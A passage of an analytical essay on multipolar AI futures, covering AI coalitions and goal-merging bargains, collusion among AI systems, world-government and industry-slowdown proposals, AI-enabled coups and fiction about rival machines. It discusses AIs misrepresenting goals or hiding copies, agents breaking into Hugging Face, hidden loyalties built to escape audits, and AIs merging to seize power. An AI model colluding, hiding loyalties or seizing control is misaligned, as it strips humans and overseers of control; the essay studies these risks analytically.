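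People might find themselves in a similar position among rival AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that even if most of the AIs were not aligned, humanity could keep some influence as part of a coalition, as small states do. If people had 10 per cent of the power and two AIs had the rest, people could tip the balance only if the AIs were within ten percentage points of each other. If people had 1 per cent, the AIs would have to be within one point. People could offer an AI the use of power stations, factories and legal authority, but robots and automated offices would make these less valuable. People would also depend on the AI to keep its promises after it had won. Coalitions therefore look more useful in the early years, when people could still demand protections that would be hard to remove later.

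### AIs that merge their goals

Two rival AIs might prefer combining to fighting. Suppose one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, the other has a 40 per cent chance, and the war would destroy a fifth of all resources. Fighting would give the stronger AI an expected 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the original resources and the weaker one 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If they split the resources peacefully in proportion to their chances of winning, they get 0.6 and 0.4, so both do better.

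As in the bargaining model of war, the stronger AI could still attack after the split. A merger would remove that danger. The two AIs would design a new one whose goals combine theirs, give it everything they control and shut themselves down. Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) calls this a "value handshake" and gives the example of two AIs, one with the goal of making paperclips and the other with the goal of making thumbtacks. In the scenario *AI 2027*, an American and a Chinese AI strike a similar bargain.

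Combining goals is harder than adding them up. Suppose the new AI tries to maximise 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks, and both take the same amount of metal. It will make only paperclips, because each piece of metal counts for more that way. One solution is to maximise

paperclips^0.6 × thumbtacks^0.4,

which is highest when 60 per cent of the metal goes into paperclips. The AIs could also draw lots, with a 60 per cent chance that the new AI makes only paperclips.

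For a merger to work, each AI must be able to read the other's goals. Otherwise, one could misrepresent its goals to get better terms, or hide a flaw in the merged AI's design. Developers can't yet reliably read the goals of their own systems, and AIs may find it just as hard to read one another's. Cryptography can help prove which program a computer is running, but this is of little use if nobody can tell what the program will try to do.

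The commitment also has to be binding. An AI that secretly kept a copy of itself and a few data centres could attack its successor later. The two rivals could hand over their resources in small steps, so that neither was ever far ahead, but this would not reveal a hidden copy.

They must also roughly agree on their chances of winning. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the resources. If the stronger AI puts its chance at 70 per cent and the weaker one puts its own at 60 per cent, they expect fighting to get them 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the original resources. Together they want 1.04, more than there is to share. If war would destroy two-fifths instead, they would want only 0.42 and 0.36, and a deal would be possible despite the disagreement.

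Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect bargains between AIs to fail because the leading AI could still attack afterwards. They make an exception for AIs designed with a basic drive to tell the truth and keep agreements. Once two AIs had merged, neither could attack the other, but they would still have to trust each other until then.

Such bargains could leave people out. If the shares reflect each party's chance of winning a war, anyone with no chance gets nothing. People would do better if one of the AIs cared about them. An aligned AI with a 10 per cent chance of winning could ask for a tenth of all resources on their behalf, or give up some of its other aims in return for the other AIs' promise to leave people alone.

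### Why many AI systems need not collude

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate against people, in which case having many of them would be no protection. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, disputes this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that copies of one system might collude in some situations, but that this is little evidence that systems with different training, information and tasks would.

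To collude, AI systems must also be able to communicate, recognise which others would go along with a plot, and have some reason to expect those others to do their part. Developers can make collusion harder by giving each system a narrow task, deleting its memory afterwards and restricting its messages. They can also ask systems to find errors in one another's work and reward those that do. If 20 systems each had an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing a plot, the chance that at least one did so would be about 88 per cent, but if they were copies that all made the same choice, it would stay at 10 per cent.

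Drexler's case is strongest for AI systems that people still assign to tasks and can switch off, and weaker for systems that control their own computers and can talk to whomever they like. In August 2026 METR, a group that tests AI models, published a report on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The report provides some evidence about how readily agents coordinate when nobody has asked them to, but those agents all used one company's models, so they are a poor test of what separately built systems would do.

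### Unification by treaty

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether several powers that survived the arrival of advanced AI might later unite by treaty. They could then stop spending on weapons, avoid wars and stop rushing to seize resources before others did. Treaties could have given states some of these benefits long ago, but it is hard to check compliance and punish violations. The parties may also fail to agree on how to divide the gains, since each has reason to hide how little it would accept.

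Advanced AI could make a treaty between rivals easier to check and enforce. For example, the parties could jointly build an AI to enforce the treaty, after inspecting its design to make sure it favoured nobody. The AI would have to be stronger than any party, so the treaty would turn a multipolar world into a singleton. The parties would also need to be able to read the AI's goals, as two AIs planning to merge would.

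Waiting to negotiate a power-sharing agreement may be a mistake. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that such agreements are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion begins. While the outcome is uncertain, two states with equal chances of winning might both prefer a guaranteed half to an even chance of everything. Once one of them has won, sharing would mean giving up half of what it already holds. The later treaty Bostrom describes is still possible if nobody wins outright, but a way to share one winner's power is least needed in that case.

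### A project that becomes a world government

*AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how a world government could arise without a treaty. In their scenario, one project is the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. If the project can align its AI, it must decide whose instructions the AI follows. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would then control that AI and the ones it helps to build. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the board would have a decisive strategic advantage, and it could choose whether to share its power, for example by publishing the model.

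A company is least likely to become the dominant power, because its government can take it over. A single government is harder to stop, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed for chip-making until it gave them a copy of its AI model. A group of governments would have fewer enemies and could include the whole chip supply chain.

MacAskill and Hadshar nevertheless conclude that the possibility of a world government makes a group of governments more desirable, because they want to avoid one-man rule. A company's AI might obey its chief executive, or shareholders who make up a tiny part of society. If several governments share control and one becomes authoritarian, the others can resist. But they also think a coalition of governments would be the hardest arrangement for rivals to stop. Someone who thinks a world government is otherwise unlikely could accept all their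 premises and still reject the coalition.

They would admit only democracies. They argue that the United States would never accept a global democracy and might build AGI alone if others insisted on one. They also cite a survey in which 64 per cent of people across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. Most disputably, they measure representation in powers of ten. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens is a gain of eight powers of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one. Excluding most of humanity looks like a small loss on this scale, but the people excluded might not accept that way of measuring it.

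Each member would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes followed population, a country could take over by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. If each country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would have at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

The number of votes needed for a decision matters as much as how the votes are divided. If the United States had 52 per cent and a simple majority decided, the other members would have no say. The 1964 agreement for Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, gave the United States about 61 per cent of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 per cent. The permanent agreement of the early 1970s limited any member to 40 per cent.

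MacAskill and Hadshar also propose an interim agreement that the members must renegotiate after some years, citing Intelsat as a precedent. They think people would design a better government after more reflection and with AI's help. However, Intelsat's members didn't control the world while their interim agreement was in force. A member that benefited from the interim terms of an AGI project could refuse to replace them, and by then there might be nobody outside the project strong enough to object.

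Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty. Without such benefits and promises, they might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the project. MacAskill and Hadshar hold all these conclusions tentatively and don't claim their design is best all things considered.

### Pacing the frontier

The leading AI companies began discussing a much more limited combination in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that they slow down improving their models so that safety work could keep up. He argued that AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of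 the internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue under the plan, and Amodei thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger.

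An agreement among equals to slow AI progress could help keep the world multipolar, because a lead of a few months gives a smaller advantage when progress is slower. This benefit depends on research itself slowing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow. Musk suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. The gap between leader and follower would then keep growing, and outsiders would find it harder to see.

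Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also agreed to admit evaluators. Anthropic had begun working with them by November, but Zvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were not giving the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Even companies that want to be checked therefore face the conflict between openness and secrecy that makes inspections difficult for states.

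An agreement between competitors to slow down may also be illegal. Within a week, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They argued that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They did not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation. The case was still going on in late October, when *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported on SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants.

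Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption, while Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that several current and former officials think existing law already allows companies to work together on safety. It discusses a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks as a possible template. That policy covers technical warnings, but it does not settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them. Those agreements are the part of Amodei's plan that would affect the race.

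Only a law could bind a company that refused to join. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also defended commercial competition as a way to keep power from concentrating. The companies thus want common rules while they continue to compete. As of early December, Congress had passed no law requiring any of these measures.

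### Those outside the agreement

Rules that the leaders write together may protect their lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning it and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that a large company can easily afford audits, whereas a small one that makes many specialised models cannot. Safety advocates reply, according to Ya Libnan, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. A law could meet part of Sacks's objection by applying only to developers with very large amounts of computing power, but it would miss some dangerous small models.

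China has a stronger complaint. Amodei wants to coordinate with it on safety while keeping the export controls that limit its supply of chips. China would have to accept limits on AI while its rivals tried to keep it behind. The Baruch Plan would have put the Soviet Union in a similar position. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described the plan to coordinate on AI as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance. Trump also rejected a slowdown, because he wants the United States to win.

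Other countries worry that the United States and China will leave them out. In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They wanted testing to be mandatory, governments to report serious incidents to one another, and possibly a United Nations body to verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed a dangerous threshold. The United States and China did not sign, and days later they set up their own dialogue. The Tribune fears that the two countries could eventually use such talks to set the rules for everyone else.

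India, Japan, South Korea and Britain didn't sign either. India has long argued that AI rules must not make the gap between the leading countries and the rest permanent, and it may gain more by keeping both Washington and Beijing interested in its support. The Tribune advises India to use that leverage now, while the two have yet to agree on what counts as an "incident" or a dangerous level of capability.

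## Concentration of power inside a state or company

Even if the United States and China agreed on rules for AI and kept each other from ruling the world, a few people could still gain control of each country. Having several powers in the world doesn't prevent this. Hitler and Stalin had both eliminated all serious rivals at home when they agreed in August 1939 to divide Eastern Europe between them. Today's world also has several powers, yet *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) reports that almost 6 billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

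Hitler broke his pact with Stalin after 22 months. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar suggested that AI systems might one day enforce such deals permanently, so that several rulers could divide the world's resources and each keep a share. She isn't sure that this is technically possible.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers have always depended on people who collect taxes, guard prisons and fire on crowds, and those people can refuse. Soviet hardliners' attempt to seize power in August 1991 collapsed within three days, after officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out.

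Suppose an illegal order has to pass through ten officials, and each has an 80 per cent chance of carrying it out. It gets all the way through only about 11 per cent of the time. If AI systems that always obey replace eight of the officials, the figure rises to 64 per cent. A ruler can therefore gain a lot without automating everything, although even one remaining official at an essential step can still stop the order. (Real officials also watch one another, so one refusal may encourage others.)

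Large projects have needed many people to cooperate. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. The leaders of such projects have to persuade their staff that the work is good, or at least acceptable. The owner of an AI workforce might not have to persuade it, and could enlarge it by buying more chips.

Workers have power over governments because they can strike and their taxes fund the state. 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* links the rise of democracy to the Industrial Revolution, when countries needed educated and empowered citizens to stay competitive. Human-level AI could reverse this. Oil states are a rough comparison because their governments can raise money without taxing many workers. Saudi Arabia has no elected national legislature, but Norway was a democracy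 before it found oil and has remained one. Established institutions may therefore survive a loss of workers' economic leverage, though Norway still needs human soldiers and officials.

All this depends on AI becoming much more capable. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI stopped improving now, she would worry only about moderate concentrations of power like those that have happened before. She also reports that leading AI researchers give AI a 50% chance of being able to do all human tasks by 2047.

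### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three risk factors that could let a small group seize a state.

A government might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the head of state rather than the law. A president who lost an election could then order them to keep him in office. This wouldn't require deception, because the systems would be doing what their designers intended.

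An AI system might have a **hidden loyalty**, appearing to serve its users while secretly working for someone else, such as a company executive, an official or a foreign government. If AI systems help to build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on, and it could eventually reach systems that the army uses.

**Exclusive access to capabilities.** Companies already use some models that they haven't released. If the best models became far better than all others at strategy, persuasion or hacking, the few people with access to them would have an advantage over everyone else, including the rest of their own government. They could also use that advantage to keep hidden loyalties from being discovered, because outsiders would have only weaker AI to search with.

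Hadshar admits that some of these scenarios may sound far-fetched, since coups almost never happen in mature democracies and armies will probably be careful with autonomous weapons. But competition with another great power could make armies rush, and plotters might need only a small force. In several past coups, a few battalions took power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

The plotters would also have to trust their AI. If it were misaligned, it might take power for itself once they had put it in charge of the army. This should deter cautious plotters, but a reckless group might try anyway and make an AI takeover easier. Even a successful coup would give its leaders control of only one country, and other powers would remain unless that country was already close to dominating them.

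### Concentration without a coup

Power could also become concentrated while elections and courts continue. In the example Hadshar gave Qureshi, Americans keep the vote, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favour their makers. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever offers the most generous payments from the state. They are getting richer, so they have little reason to complain. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and what the country invests in.

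Hadshar expects several causes to reinforce one another. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, the government would have less reason to serve its citizens. Very rich companies could buy influence, or grow so large that governments could not enforce decisions against them. And if people relied on AI systems to understand events, whoever controlled those systems could make it harder for people to notice what was happening.

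Rapid progress would make the problem worse. If AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, a four-year presidential term would contain forty years' worth. A court case that lasted three years might end with a ruling on AI systems that nobody used anymore. Institutions can move slowly even in an emergency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of American regulators, who held a key meeting on the Pfizer covid vaccine almost a month after the final trial results, possibly because they had to give 15 days' public notice.

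Qureshi doubted that people would believe what an AI told them about its powerful owners. Hadshar replied that people have learned to trust much of what they read on the internet, and that subtle bias would be more dangerous than bias so obvious that everyone stopped using AI. She also worried about judges and journalists, who may need AI to keep up with new information.

Her story is least convincing if many companies sell AI advisers. Each company would have a reason to expose bias in its competitors' advisers, and users could compare the advisers' answers. Competition would help less on questions where the companies all wanted the same thing, such as low taxes on AI.

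### How foreign rivalry affects power at home

A foreign rival gives leaders a reason to demand more power. In an invented scenario in Hadshar's article, an American company, Apex AI, automates AI research in 2029, and Chinese developers follow within months. The US government responds with Project Fortress, which puts all American AI development under a classified council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers.

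By 2032 Apex wants to merge with another company, which would give the combined firm 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. The president tries to block the merger, but the attempt fails after the council's economic models predict that blocking it would let China overtake the United States. The models run on Apex's technology and are subtly biased in its favour, but their prediction is hard to dismiss because the Chinese competition is real. By 2035 Apex's executives could openly take control of the council, but they already get the decisions they want from it.

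*AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) considers what might happen if the US government took control of AI development. Other governments might start their own programmes for fear of being left behind. Nationalising AI in one country could therefore lead to concentration of power in others.

Rivalry can also leave too little time for other branches of government to take part in a decision. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that it would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times as fast, and quotes Robert Kennedy's view that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. In a crisis that short, a president would have a good excuse, and perhaps a real need, to act without Congress.

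But foreign rivals can also protect people from their own rulers. Other powers conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union collapsed after falling behind countries with a different system. Rivals give citizens somewhere to flee. Roughly three million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. A ruler who needs engineers can try to keep them by treating them well, or can stop them from leaving, as East Germany did.

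As advanced AI replaces human labour, rivalry between states may do less to protect people from their rulers while still helping those rulers gain power. A ruler whose machines did all the work would lose little if engineers left, and other countries would gain less by admitting them. Competition would no longer give the ruler much reason to educate people or keep them healthy. But the ruler could still cite foreign threats to justify secrecy and emergency powers as easily as before. A badly governed state might eventually lose to a better-governed one, but this can take a long time, as with the Soviet Union, which lasted 69 years.

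### One national project or several companies

Some Americans already want the government to take over AI development. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that oligarchs should not control a technology it compares to a weapon of mass destruction. The idea has supporters on the right too. Mike Masnick's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (Techdirt, 2026) mocks Republicans who used to call Democrats socialists and now give the government ownership stakes in private companies. Such a stake can bring the government money and influence while leaving several companies in competition, so it is a much smaller change than merging them into one national project would be.

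Merging a country's advanced AI projects into one would probably bring more secrecy. Harry Truman was vice-president for nearly three months in 1945 without knowing what the Manhattan Project was building. AI companies keep secrets too, but they have to sell products, and an unhappy researcher can leave for a competitor. If there were only one project, a researcher who objected to it would have nowhere else in the country to do the same work.

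A single project could be easier to protect from theft. If five companies have similar models and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of losing its model to a foreign spy, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 67 per cent. A single project with the same security would face a 20 per cent chance, and a government could probably guard it better.

Having several AI suppliers can reduce the risk from hidden loyalties. Suppose three companies each supply a third of an army's AI systems, and each company's systems have an independent 10 per cent chance of containing a hidden loyalty. The chance that all three companies' systems do is one in a thousand, and they would probably not be loyal to the same person. If a single project with the same risk supplied the whole army, the chance that every system was compromised would be 10 per cent. However, using three suppliers raises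 the chance that at least one is compromised to 27 per cent, which matters if a third of the army is enough for a coup.

A national project would answer to elected leaders, and Congress could hold hearings and cut its budget. Those checks work badly if most members of Congress don't know what the project is doing. Company executives answer to directors and shareholders, who may care mainly about profit, but a government can investigate a company more easily than it can investigate itself. Ackerman's proposal would transfer control of AI from the oligarchs to the sitting president.

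The case for having several companies is therefore strongest on internal checks and weakest on theft. It also depends on the companies remaining separate. If one pulled far ahead, or they all relied on the same government contract, much of the advantage of having several would disappear.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

A government can control an AI company without owning it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most powerful models. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

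Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described it as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government feared that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of this, and that the bypass method had revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government's letter gave no details that could be used to check its account.

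Anthropic did not object to government control in principle. Two days before the order, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Amodei's case for stronger regulation, including mandatory testing. Anthropic wanted a law to set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts, and said this order did not meet that standard.

Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. For a few days, these organizations could use Mythos while the public still couldn't use Fable, the version with stronger safeguards. The government then lifted the remaining restrictions, and Fable was available again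 by 1 July. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release.

A company valued at $965 billion obeyed a letter from the American government within hours. This is strong evidence that the government can still control AI companies in the United States, at least when it acts openly and they comply. It also means that a few officials can decide who may use a leading model. Testing models before release may prevent disasters, but it gives the executive branch access before Congress, the courts or the public, unless they also take part in the testing.

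Companies can sometimes restrain governments. In its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, Anthropic acted much like an officer who refuses an order. But Bove notes that the company still relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to settle. A government can pressure one company more easily than it can pressure thousands of soldiers, and it may find another company willing to do the work.

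### Why power might stay distributed

AI may never become powerful enough to make any of this possible. Hadshar also accepts that an intelligence explosion might be weak or not happen at all, in which case no company could keep a large lead. Existing laws might be enough to share the gains from automation and prevent the misuse of AI workforces. Voters, journalists, officials and rival companies all stand to lose from extreme concentration, and AI could help them organise. Some politicians and executives would oppose it just to protect their own power.

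Pavel and colleagues expected powerful AI applications to spread widely as computing power grew and open models improved. The short leads of today's AI developers fit this more optimistic view. Adam Thierer, who opposes central control of AI, writes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution has eventually led to calls for such control.

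But access to the same model doesn't give everyone the same power. If a government runs ten million copies and a newspaper can afford ten, the government has a million times as much AI labour. Pavel and colleagues also wrote in 2023 that computing power was widely available to companies large and small. This is a poor description of frontier AI today, because a few companies own most of the chips.

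Whether institutions adapt may depend mainly on how much time they have. Hadshar told Qureshi that today's checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed. They have a much better chance of adapting if AI takes thirty years to replace most workers than if it takes three.

### Safeguards and their limits

Hadshar recommends giving Congress and independent auditors access to the best AI when it is too dangerous to release to everyone. If a president's AI could write a legal defence of an emergency decree in minutes, a congressional committee with an equally good system could answer it just as quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also proposes spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries. But giving more people access creates more chances for theft, and a committee run by the president's allies might choose not to use its AI against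 him.

Auditors can also test AI systems for hidden loyalties. If 10 per cent of systems had one and an audit found 80 per cent of these without raising false alarms, only about 2 per cent of the systems that passed would still have one. The real figure could be much higher if somebody had designed the loyalty to escape the audit. Strong security inside the company would make it harder to tamper with the model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks developers to guard against threats from inside as well as outside.

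Developers could train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power. This is the most direct replacement for human officers who disobey orders. But if a president and a court disagree about what the law requires, the system needs a way to decide between them. A leader could also change the law first, or order engineers to retrain the system. Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem* summarises Amodei's proposals to limit what the state may do, such as restricting the domestic use of autonomous weapons. Amodei also wants citizens to have a right to use AI when they deal with the state.

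Stronger legal protection would make it safer for employees to report a plot. This protection would help less as companies replace employees with AI, because fewer people might notice a plot. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could partly make up for this.

People in power might remove any of these safeguards that became inconvenient. Publicity about the danger could also give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or lead them to do it before somebody else does.

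Measures that restrain one group may help another. Closer government oversight makes it harder for a company to stage a coup but easier for officials to misuse the company's AI. Hadshar gives the example of a well-meaning company that secretly adds a mechanism to disable its systems if the government uses them to seize power. A good audit would find and remove the mechanism. The company could instead write its limits into the contract, but the government would have to accept them, and the Pentagon did not accept Anthropic's.

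## Rival powers and machines in fiction

Novelists and screenwriters imagined machines seizing power long before anyone could build such machines. Five of their works are useful thought experiments because each makes clear who the powers are, what they can observe about one another and why their rivalry ends as it does.

| Work | Powers | What they can see | How the rivalry ends |
|---|---|---|---|
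| *Colossus* (D. F. Jones's novel, 1966; film, 1970) | An American and a Soviet defence computer | The computers find each other, but people can't follow what they exchange | Merger, then rule over the world |
| *Neuromancer* (William Gibson, 1984) | Two halves of one AI, the family that owns them, a police force | The police watch the AIs but are slow to notice the people working for one | Merger |
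| *The Peace War* (Vernor Vinge, 1984) | A world government, inventors in hiding | The government looks for the wrong kind of machine | A monopoly collapses |
| *The Dark Forest* (Liu Cixin, 2008) | Earth, an alien civilisation, unknown others | The aliens see everything on Earth except people's thoughts | Stalemate |
| *Person of Interest* (television, 2011 to 2016) | Two surveillance AIs | The stronger AI watches almost everyone but can't find its rival | A long period of hiding, then a fight that only one survives |

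### Machines that join forces

In *Colossus*, the American government gives a computer of the same name, housed in the Rocky Mountains, irreversible control of its nuclear weapons. The president expects this to make the world safer because the machine has no emotions and is impregnable. The Soviet Union has secretly built a similar machine called Guardian. In the film, the CIA had noticed a large Soviet project but didn't know what it was until Colossus identified it, almost immediately after starting work.

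In the film, Colossus asks for a link to Guardian. Both governments agree, and the American president hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do. The two computers start with simple arithmetic and soon exchange mathematics that no human understands. When the governments cut the link, each machine launches a nuclear missile at the other's country, and the governments restore the link. The computers then act as one and take over the world.

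Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons protect a state from domination fails in this plot, because the machine that controls the Soviet arsenal changes sides and nobody has to find and destroy the weapons. The merger is also easier than the goal merging described earlier, because both computers exist to prevent an attack, and a single machine that commands every missile can do that for both countries. The plot depends on people making two mistakes, which are giving up control permanently and supplying the channel. The agreement between the United States and China to keep AI out of nuclear command is aimed at the first mistake.

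The two governments do eventually cooperate against the machine. In the film they start replacing the missiles' triggers with fakes, but the job should take three years, far too long when Colossus can attack within minutes. Colossus notices and detonates two of the missiles in their silos.

In *Neuromancer*, people have seen this danger coming. An international police force, the Turing Registry, enforces strict limits on AI. The rich Tessier-Ashpool family owns two AIs, Wintermute and Neuromancer, which are halves of a single planned mind. Wintermute has a built-in need to join the other half but can't do it alone, because a person has to give a password at a terminal in the family's home in orbit. (Neuromancer doesn't want the merger and tries to prevent it.)

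Wintermute therefore hires people. It rebuilds the personality of a broken soldier and uses him to recruit a hacker, a mercenary and an illusionist. The soldier forces the hacker to work by putting slow-acting poison in his blood, and the hacker learns only gradually who his real employer is. The team obtains a Chinese military virus to break through Neuromancer's defences. Turing officers arrest the hacker, but Wintermute kills them.

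The police focus on AIs, but most of the preparation consists of crimes committed by humans. A real regulator that tested models and counted chips could also miss a plot like this. To detect it, the regulator would need to know whom an AI was paying and what it had asked those people to do.

The merged AI soon finds evidence of another mind like itself near the star Alpha Centauri. If that mind could reach Earth, the merged AI would not be the only power there for long, even if it had come to dominate the planet.

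### Rivals in hiding

The conquest in *The Peace War* ends 51 years before the main story starts. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California invent a machine that encloses anything in an impenetrable mirrored sphere, called a bobble. The laboratory's administrators use it to enclose the world's weapons and military bases, along with some entire cities and governments, and win a short war. They name themselves the Peace Authority and outlaw technological progress to protect their monopoly. This one invention gives them a decisive strategic advantage for half a century.

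They lose it partly because their own generators need enormous amounts of power and they assume that a rival's would too. One of the original inventors, who has gone into hiding, builds a far smaller generator that relies on clever computation instead. The rebels can therefore prepare without the large installations that the Authority expects to see. A government that only counted its rivals' chips could miss a better AI algorithm in the same way.

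Vinge's Authority also doesn't understand its own weapon. It thinks everyone inside a bobble suffocates, but time stops inside, and the bobbles burst after about fifty years. The crew of a military spaceplane emerges from one alive and ready to fight. The rebels then attack the Authority's power supply. The Authority had decades to study the invention that kept it in power, but it put its effort into stopping other people's research.

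In *Person of Interest*, an AI called "the Machine" starts with a lead over its rival, Samaritan, but ends up in hiding. The programmer Harold Finch built the Machine for the American government to predict terrorist attacks from surveillance data, and it has been running for years when a private company tries to bring Samaritan into service. The Machine directs Finch's team to a congressman whose support Samaritan needs, and the team realises that the Machine may want them to kill him. They refuse, and Samaritan gains access to the government's cameras and starts hunting them.

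The leader in the Lag-Attack-Defense model attacks automatically, but here the leader's human allies have scruples and its rival doesn't. An aligned AI that arrives first could lose its lead in the same way. It would be safer with defences that don't require killing anyone, which Finch's team mostly lacks.

The weaker side then survives by hiding. Finch's allies tamper with Samaritan's servers so that it can't recognise seven people under their new identities. The Machine has no data centre for Samaritan to find, because it has spread itself through equipment on the American power grid. When Samaritan works this out and attacks the grid, the team escapes with a compressed copy of the Machine in a briefcase. After they restart it, it can't reliably tell who is dangerous. Hiding has kept the Machine alive but made it less capable, so it can't win by waiting. Finch finally releases a virus that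 destroys both AIs, apart from a copy of each that reaches a satellite, where the Machine's copy wins.

### The dark forest

In Liu's novel, an invasion fleet from the planet Trisolaris will reach Earth in about 400 years. Meanwhile, the Trisolarans watch everything on Earth through tiny, invisible computers, which also hold back human science. The computers can't read minds, so the United Nations gives four people almost unlimited resources to carry out plans they explain to nobody. Trisolaris's human agents work out three of the plans by studying what the planners do.

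The fourth planner, Luo Ji, starts by assuming that survival is the first need of every civilisation, and that civilisations keep expanding while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.

- **The chain of suspicion.** Two distant civilisations can't know each other's intentions. Even if both are peaceful, neither can be sure that the other believes this, so each has to worry that the other will strike out of fear.
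- **The technological explosion.** A primitive civilisation may advance so quickly that it overtakes its observer, so its present weakness is no reassurance.

Luo concludes that if a civilisation reveals its position, another that notices will destroy it. He compares the universe to a dark forest full of armed hunters, each keeping quiet. Greg Bear used a version of the idea in his novel *The Forge of God* (1987), before it was called the dark forest.

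A simple calculation shows what the argument needs. Suppose a civilisation would lose D if it were destroyed, and an attack on a newly discovered neighbour would cost it c. The attack always works, but with probability r it reveals the attacker to someone who destroys it in turn. If the attacker leaves the neighbour alone, the neighbour will destroy it with probability q. Attacking is better if

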